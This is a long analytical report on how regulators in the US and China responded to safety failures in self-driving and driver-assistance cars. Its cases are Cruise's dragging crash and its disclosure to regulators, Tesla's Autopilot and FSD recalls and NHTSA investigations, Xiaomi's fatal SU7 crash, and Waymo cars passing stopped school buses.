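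The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. Cruise had designed its software to either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending partly on where the impact was. The software had an inaccurate position for her and classified the crash as a side impact, so it tried to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error about the lane's edge, the software did not treat the spot as a valid place to stop. The car set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet.

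A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. The car's left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after it first hit her. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona may have seen some of this. According to a colleague's notes, one of them remembered seeing and hearing the bumps, and another said the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them.

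In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise recalled 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect. The remedy was an update to the software that detects collisions and selects the response. Cruise wrote that with the update the car would have stayed where it was, but did not explain how it had changed the logic. It had already installed the update in test cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

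Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), an earlier version of the filing, estimates that such a collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of even one such collision in 5 million miles is between about 5 and 39 per cent, so a company that relied on its fleet to collect examples could wait years for a second one. Cruise hardly needed one, because engineers can write a rule that a car should not move while a person may be underneath it. The most reliable fix was to redesign the car's response, although more data might have helped the software to track a person lying on the ground, and the map also needed correcting.

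The recall covered only what the cars did after a collision. NHTSA was also investigating how they behaved around pedestrians beforehand, after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### What Cruise told the authorities

An engineer at Cruise posted a message about the dragging at 3.45 a.m. on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, the company's leaders knew about it by that morning, and more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew before the company met officials later that day.

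No one from Cruise mentioned the dragging in the first meetings with NHTSA or the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of it and answer any questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Quinn Emanuel could not be certain which video the DMV saw. But NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.

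Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports, which had wrongly blamed the company's car for the first impact and left out the Nissan. Journalists saw a video that ended before the Cruise car reached the woman. Cruise's correction was also misleading, because the company kept giving the media this incomplete version after it had the full recording.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, and of showing officials only part of the recording. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and that this had impeded its oversight. The suspension also rested on safety, since the DMV's public notice declared the cars unsafe for public operation. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars everywhere, citing its estimate of the risk,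 the DMV's decision and a wish to improve trust.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no evidence that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. In a November 2024 agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise for incomplete crash reports, and the CPUC had imposed one of $112,500.

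### Design, candour or money

Faulty design largely explains what the cars did, but not why the programmes ended. Uber had corrected the main faults within nine months, and Cruise had an update ready in about five weeks. If the pull-over logic had been Cruise's only problem, the DMV could have imposed a narrower restriction, like those that later applied to Waymo's cars after problems on flooded roads and closed freeway lanes. For example, it could have let the cars keep driving provided they stayed still after any collision until a person had checked them.

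A condition like that requires trust, because the DMV depended on Cruise to tell it what had gone wrong, how rare the fault was and whether the update worked. After Cruise left the most serious part of the crash out of its briefing, the DMV had good reason to doubt the rest of what the company told it. Although its engineers could fix the software in weeks, Cruise had no comparable way to regain the DMV's trust.

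Uber's experience gives some support to this view. The company gave the NTSB comprehensive data, discussed its changes with investigators and obtained a permit from Pennsylvania within the year. Honesty may help a company return to the road, but it does not prevent a suspension after someone has died. Arizona had suspended Uber eight days after the fatal crash without accusing it of hiding anything.

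Uber and GM both seem to have withdrawn for financial reasons. Uber was making heavy losses during the pandemic when it gave up its self-driving unit, two years after resuming testing. Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on the company since 2016. In June 2023 GM's chief executive repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Eighteen months later GM withdrew, citing growing competition in robotaxis and the time and money needed to expand the business.

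Suspending the fleet after the crashes also hurt Cruise financially, because its driverless cars earned nothing while they were off the road and Waymo kept driving and expanding. When Cruise issued another recall in 2024 for unexpected braking, NHTSA noted that the driverless cars would receive the repair before returning to service. They never returned, so the pull-over fix was never tested on driverless cars in traffic.

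Outsiders can't easily tell how much the loss of trust contributed to GM's decision. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about communications between the two companies.

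## Driver assistance at Tesla and in China

The operator Uber trained and paid to supervise its test car still looked away. Car owners who use driver assistance do the same job unpaid, and may go for months without having to intervene. Regulators in both the United States and China have had to deal with drivers who rely too much on systems that can miss hazards. The American regulator, NHTSA, has mostly investigated after crashes and left the repair to Tesla. The Chinese government has also tried to control what carmakers may claim, test on customers and install by software update.

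Tesla has offered two such systems. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with automatic steering within a lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, responds to traffic lights and follows a route. Both are only driver assistance, despite FSD's name.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after cars using it repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or relevant, or the evidence was unclear. Another 75 involved an early version of FSD, and 37 did not fit any category. The remaining 467 fell into three types.

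| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The car drove into a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver unintentionally switched off the steering while the cruise control stayed on | 111 |

The first type was the deadliest, with 13 fatal crashes and 14 deaths. For 109 crashes of this type, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, during which a car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet. In 82 per cent of the crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

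All these drivers had met Tesla's requirements for paying attention, so a driver could pass the car's checks without watching the road. NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver assistance and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak driver checks with a system that worked in a wide range of conditions.

A poorly designed handover explains much of the third type. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autopilot stopped steering but kept its speed. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed within five seconds. The rival systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering while the driver steered, then resumed it. More driving data would not have fixed the handover, though it might have helped Autopilot recognise some of the obstacles in the first type.

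The investigation did not establish how often Autopilot crashes. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device deployed, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police. Its cars also needed a working antenna and a phone signal to report a crash.

### Two million cars and a five-part remedy

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for about 2.03 million cars. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy:

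- An optional setting under which turning the wheel cancels the cruise control as well as the steering, so that the car slows noticeably and the driver realises that Autopilot is off.
- Stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and signs away from highways.
- Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly cut off for inattention.
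- On the Model 3 and Model Y, larger warnings placed higher on the screen.

The suspension restricts individual drivers, and the other four parts redesign the interface or the monitoring. None of the five improved Autopilot's ability to detect obstacles. Tesla also did not confine Autopilot to highways, although its use elsewhere was one of the problems the recall addressed.

NHTSA opened its recall query less than five months later. It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In 9 the car hit something ahead, 6 involved loss of grip, and 5 followed an unintended override. When NHTSA's testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2024)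 that he struggled to believe Tesla had done much analysis to show the changes would improve safety.

The remedy did not prevent those 20 crashes, but it may have prevented others. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, about 17 a month, compared with roughly 4 or 5 a month after the recall. The improvement could be real, but the second count was preliminary and covered only cars known to have the update, so it may have missed some crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for Autopilot's weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would allow a proper comparison, but apparently neither has published one.

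Tesla had also sent out separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and collisions in turning lanes. NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. If crashes fell after December 2023, these updates might be part of the reason, which makes the effect of the warnings even harder to isolate.

### Why Tesla removed the radar

Radar can measure the distance and relative speed of objects even when glare or fog spoils a camera image. It also produces misleading reflections, and engineers need rules for combining its data with the camera images. In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop fitting forward radar to the Model 3 and Model Y. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued on X that extra sensors can reduce safety, because when radar and camera data conflict, the software has to choose between them.

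Tesla's engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the American site Electrek. He also reportedly conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

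Sudden braking is one of the few problems with figures from after the change. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 after owners complained that their cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph on highways with nothing in front of them. Complaints had increased when Tesla switched to using only cameras, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). They also increased after news of a separate Tesla braking recall in 2021, so some of the rise may reflect publicity. Tesla updated the software, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the early part of 2026. NHTSA then closed the case.

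That supports Tesla's view, because the company reduced sudden braking without restoring the radar. But sudden braking is a false alarm, and a system that brakes less readily may also miss more real hazards. The braking figures therefore need to be considered alongside what happens when a camera misses a real object.

### Ten billion miles

Tesla's main argument for doing without radar is that its fleet supplies enough examples to train a camera system for almost any situation. The company has claimed on X that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, about as much as a person might drive in 50 years. According to the post, FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation "no matter how rare".

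In his *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016), Musk expected regulators worldwide to want about 6 billion miles before approving self-driving. In January 2026, he wrote on X that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a very long tail of complexity. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first concerns regulatory approval and the second concerns training.

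At half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, Tesla's fleet covers about 206 million miles a day and would reach 10 billion in seven weeks. Musk presumably meant a narrower count, such as miles driven with FSD on. He did not explain why 10 billion would be enough. Whether it is enough depends on how often the remaining rare events occur, and Waymo's studies found diminishing returns from more data.

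More footage also cannot show what glare hid from the camera, but engineers can sometimes use later frames to label what was hidden, and they can train the software to recognise glare and slow down.

Tesla also cites its safety record. In *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), the company's figures for North America over 12 months are:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 6,006,200 |
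| Tesla driven manually with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver | 660,164 |

Tesla advertises the ninefold difference between the first and last rows. The threefold difference between the first two is more informative, since it compares similar cars. Even that comparison could be misleading, because drivers decide when to use FSD and take over when they expect trouble. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's current investigation of FSD goes back 15 seconds. No outside body has audited Tesla's figures.

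In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD and claimed that it handled critical situations 25 times better. It has not defined a critical situation or named the baseline. Only the first group of customers was receiving the update, so the claim is very unlikely to be based on their crash record. Tesla credits the improvement largely to a part of the vision system that it trained on millions of internet videos. If that is right, the gain came partly from data that other companies could also collect and from a change in the model's design, not only from more driving.

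### When the cameras cannot see

NHTSA began a separate investigation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Investigators are also looking at six more recent incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The person killed was a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

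When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced software to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which the alert was late or absent and FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

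The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on better detection software the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the new software might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that the new software fails in some of the same conditions as the old version. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all of them consistently.

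Tesla said in April 2025 that it had another way to handle glare, which it calls "direct photon-counting". It told investors that this eliminated the loss of performance. At the time of the upgrade, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so it does not prove that Tesla regretted removing the radar.

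Another request concerns Tesla's 2024 decision to turn the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. This may have been reasonable if the alert had sounded too often, since drivers learn to ignore frequent alarms. But a driver who is not looking at the screen would miss a silent alert, and inattentive drivers were the reason for the Autopilot recall a few months earlier.

NHTSA also wants to know how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train the detection software, when it added more, where it set the detection threshold and how many errors resulted. For updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, Tesla must state whether it added data, improved labels or adjusted thresholds, and whether the software then missed more hazards. The answers could show NHTSA whether Tesla responded with more data or a redesign. Recall filings rarely make this possible.

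The deadline was 12 August 2026, and the analysis was still open in October. NHTSA usually aims to finish within 18 months, which would be around September 2027. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA has not ordered one or asked Tesla to put the radar back.

Outsiders can follow little of this. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the earlier stage of the investigation were Tesla's redactions or requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Redactions also obscure individual crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert,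 2026) reports another death, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal crashes. The redactions make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and NHTSA to tell whether the system caused a crash or was merely on at the time.

### A driver who said he was asleep

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through flares and cones into closed lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car at freeway speed and seriously injured two officers. The 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

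His statement is the main evidence that FSD was on. Investigators have not independently confirmed it, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and the California Highway Patrol has not released the car's software version. If he is right, FSD failed to respond to a marked road closure, and the monitoring failed to stop a sleeping driver from continuing. If FSD was off, the crash may have nothing to do with it. The Highway Patrol stressed that drivers remain responsible either way, although a jury in the Benavides case had already found Tesla partly liable for a death in an Autopilot crash.

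Tesla changed its driver monitoring again the following month. Version 15 can track the attention of more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses but is less strict in the faster driving profiles, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla has not published evidence that less monitoring is safe at higher speeds, where a driver has less time to react.

Another update that month goes in the opposite direction by letting the car switch on FSD to avoid a collision when a person driving manually does not seem to be paying enough attention. It can also do so when the driver may have turned FSD off by accident, according to Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »*. This could prevent crashes like the 111 in NHTSA's Autopilot analysis that involved unintended overrides. But the update works only on newer cars, and FSD needs supervision that an inattentive driver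 may not provide.

### What Tesla may call it

NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" in 2024 because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Rival companies use words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA did not require Tesla to change the name, and Tesla did not change it as part of the recall.

A California law passed in 2022 restricts companies from marketing driver assistance as full self-driving. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses manufacturers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla over its advertising. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. It gave Tesla time to correct them and said it would otherwise suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it stopped using "Autopilot" in its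 California marketing. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence.

Tesla still sold the system as FSD (Supervised) in the United States in November 2026. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report on Tesla's efforts to win EU approval, describes a name change to "Tesla Assisted Driving". So Tesla can evidently market the system under a plainer name when it needs to.

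Drivers still hear other claims about a system after its name changes. In a July letter, NHTSA quoted 15 statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each was accurate. When a user asked whether he could text while using FSD, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" when NHTSA was already investigating crashes in poor visibility. A driver who reads such posts may take the word "Supervised" less seriously.

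### A barrier on a Chinese expressway

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province and killed three young women. Roadworks had closed the lane and diverted traffic to the other side of the road. Three days later Xiaomi, a phone maker that had started selling cars a year earlier, published a timeline from the car's data.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Driver assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
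| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild warning about distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits a concrete barrier |

The obstacle warning came two to four seconds before impact, when the barrier was probably between 60 and 110 metres away. A driver at 116 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 110 metres to stop. This driver reacted in less than 1.5 seconds but apparently still had too little room, and the last recorded speed before the crash was about 97 km/h. An attentive driver might have seen the roadworks earlier, and the timeline lists no attention warning in the seven and a half minutes before the obstacle alert.

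Like Autopilot, the car had warned the driver to pay attention but had not ensured that they did. It also recognised the closure late. The version that crashed had no lidar, a laser sensor that Xiaomi fitted to more expensive versions, and the company said that its automatic emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. Better sensors or more training examples of roadworks might have brought an earlier warning, but Xiaomi's timeline alone is not enough to determine which would have worked.

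### Rules before the next crash

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called carmakers to a meeting on 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash. Reuters reported that the ministry told them not to use terms such as "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also told them to stop testing unfinished features on customers and to get approval before using over-the-air updates to change driver assistance in cars already sold.

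These limits applied to the whole industry, whereas California had acted against one company. They also addressed the risk that an untested update could introduce a new fault into every car at once, which a recall can correct only afterwards. But approval takes time, so the rules could also delay updates that fix dangerous faults.

On 19 September 2025, China's market regulator announced a recall of 116,887 standard-version Xiaomi SU7s. It said the highway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene in time. Xiaomi's remedy was an over-the-air update. The recall concerned what the car could recognise and how it responded, unlike Tesla's Autopilot recall, which concerned the driver's attention. It is unclear from the public description whether Xiaomi retrained its model,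 rewrote rules or did both.

In the same week, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect for new models on 1 January 2027. Carmakers would have to submit documents for review and pass trials on test tracks and public roads. The draft covers systems ranging from those that steer within a single lane to those that follow a navigation route. Cars would have to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, escalate their warnings, and respond if the driver still did not take over.

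In the United States, Tesla decides whether its driver assistance is ready to sell. Under the Chinese draft, a company would have to show before selling a system that it can handle specified hazards and detect an inattentive driver. This would probably catch some design faults before anyone was hurt. It is less suited to rare situations, because engineers can prepare for a published set of tests and still miss a roadworks layout that the tests leave out.

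### Which remedies have results

| Remedy | Main example | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Tesla's 2023 recall | 20 early crashes in updated cars, with no published crash rate |
| Driver monitoring | Tesla's recall and later updates; China's draft standard | No crash rates before and after from either regulator |
| Sensors and perception | Tesla's camera-only system | Fewer sudden-braking incidents; better detection might have affected 3 of 9 low-visibility crashes |
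| Names and advertising | California and China | None from either regulator |
| Tests before sale | China's draft standard | None yet, as the planned start is 2027 |

Sudden braking is the only problem with data showing a decline over several years, and those data are driver reports that are not adjusted for mileage. Neither country has published a before-and-after crash rate for the most serious failure, in which the system misses a hazard and the driver is not watching.

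Driver monitoring probably has the strongest case among the untested remedies, because it does not depend on predicting which hazard the system will miss. NHTSA's analysis supports this, since more than half the drivers in its timed collisions had at least five seconds to see what they hit. But monitoring would have helped less in crashes where the hazard was visible for under two seconds, or where fog or glare also blinded the driver. To avoid those crashes, the car has to slow down before it can detect the obstacle, and a camera-only car has to detect that its view is poor.

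China's planned start date could provide better evidence. If new models have to meet the standard before older ones, researchers could compare the two groups' crash rates per kilometre driven with driver assistance on, provided that the regulator collects and publishes the mileage. In the United States, the weekly Autopilot mileage that NHTSA requested in 2024 would serve the same purpose.

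## Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions on a two-lane road without a median to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The bus signals the stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Austin's school district asked for a restriction, Waymo redesigned its software, and the two then collected more data together. The cars still passed some stopped buses afterwards, and in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the redesign had worked.

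### How the fault arose

Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's recall report 25E084, this feature began causing the fault only after the company changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

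| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Software release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars commit 12 violations that bring citations and that the company later links to the fault |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
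| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems |

The August release introduced a fault that earlier versions did not have. The hotfix made waiting for a school bus a higher priority than moving out of another vehicle's way. More training data might have improved the predictions, but the car would still have driven off whenever a prediction was wrong. The new rule should keep the car in place even then, so redesign suits this fault.

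Waymo could also have considered rolling back to the software it used before August. That might have been quicker than the hotfix, which reached the last car 18 days after the committee approved it and eight weeks after the first known case. But a rollback would also have undone any other improvements in the newer releases, and Waymo has not publicly explained how it weighed the two options.

### The district asks for a restriction

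On 17 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The Atlanta incident also led the Austin Independent School District to review video from its buses. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of the district's bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo. The video showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

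On 20 November, Austin ISD's lawyers demanded in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had made deeper changes to the software and could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. One recording showed a Waymo car passing a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

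The lawyers also argued that the update had failed, because five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that the update was in place. But Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November. All five could therefore have involved cars that still had the old software, so they are poor evidence of whether the update worked. They do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

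Waymo refused to stop operating during those hours. At a meeting in November, its representatives rejected the district's view that the cars threatened students, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026). When Waymo announced the recall in early December, it said it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Its safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses* (2025) that performance was now "better than human drivers in this important area".

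The district could not force the company to comply. Texas has barred cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and new state rules were not due to take effect until May 2026. The district's police could issue tickets, and Waymo paid each one on time. NHTSA did not order a restriction, but on 24 November its defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving in those hours or planned to, whether it had a suitable software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later Waymo's Safety Board decided to file one.

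The restriction would very probably have prevented most of the later violations in Austin, since it covered the hours when the district's buses were carrying children. It would also have taken the cars off the road for just over eight hours of each school day, including the commuting peaks. Some passengers would have gone by human-driven car instead, and human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses too. If Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around buses, the restriction could have left children slightly worse off. The justification for Waymo's refusal therefore depended on its claim about human drivers, for which it did not publish the figures.

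### Two cars, seven buses and four hours

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The session lasted four hours. A Waymo spokesperson called it a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

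The session, with two cars in a car park, added little to the data Waymo already had, because its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. The benefit was that staff could choose the examples. They could switch the lights on and off, extend the stop arm and repeat the test on the next make of bus, and engineers would know the correct label for every frame. But a car park has no oncoming traffic or children stepping off the kerb, and a car may have a much better view of the bus there than on a busy street.

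The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said Waymo had "another two or three violations" after the session. Koopman treats the session as a failed attempt to train the cars, but these violations do not show whether the data was useful. Retraining takes time, and Waymo said in January that it was still reviewing what it had learned. It has not said whether it trained on the recordings.

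The data also had little to do with the fault that the recall addressed. A car with that fault had already begun to respond to the bus, but it drove on because of how the software ranked two goals. Better recognition of flashing lights would help when a car is unsure whether the bus's signals are on. An event in January showed that Waymo had that problem too.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

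Three human-driven vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human-driven vehicle went by. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. A fifth human-driven vehicle followed it, and nobody crashed.

Remote assistance redesigns the role people play in the system. Koopman worries that an overconfident car will not request help. In this case, the car correctly stopped and requested help, but the human check then led it to commit a violation.

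Even very accurate assistants will make such mistakes if they get enough requests. Suppose the fleet encounters 2,000 stopped buses a week and requests help with 5 per cent of them. Assistants who are right 99 per cent of the time will answer, on average, one of those 100 requests wrongly each week. The check still helps if the cars would have made more mistakes by themselves, but it does harm if they request help mainly when they have already stopped safely, because a wrong answer can then only make things worse.

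The design of the question may also matter. It combines whether the vehicle is a school bus with whether its signals are on, so a single "No" does not show which part the assistant was answering. The NTSB has not explained the mistake or said what the assistant could see. Several vehicles driving past the bus might have suggested that its signals were off, but that is speculation.

A safer arrangement would favor waiting, because driving on too early can kill a child, while waiting too long behind a bus holds up traffic for a minute or so. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before a car moves, or keep the car still for as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm. Either change would leave more cars stuck beside parked buses, the kind of obstruction that Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was meant to prevent.

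On 3 December, a month before the event, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

### What the update repaired

The update addressed one cause of illegal passing, but there were clearly others. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that Atlanta's schools count their cases from May 2025. That was about three months before the faulty software was released. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars in Austin had not stopped before reaching the bus, whereas the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping.

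The Atlanta event that prompted NHTSA's investigation may have had another cause too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street on 22 September, stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, close to students getting off. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were out of the car's view. If so, the car needed a rule for buses whose signals are out of view, such as waiting until the bus leaves.

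| Failure | Example | Effect of the November update |
|---|---|---|
| Car moves off so as not to block a priority vehicle | The 12 linked citations | Directly addresses it |
| Car cannot see the bus's signals | Atlanta, 22 September 2025, by Waymo's account | Unclear; the update included other changes around school buses |
| Remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Austin, 12 January 2026 | None on the wrong answer itself |
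| Cause not public | Austin, 1 and 19 December 2025 and 14 January 2026 | Unknown |

The two December cases are the most awkward for Waymo. On 1 December, two weeks after the last car got the update, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*. On 19 December a car slowed but did not quite stop, then carried on while an adult and a child were crossing to a bus. From the outside, this looks very much like the fault that led to Waymo's recall. Either the update did not cover every case or something else in the software produces the same behaviour.

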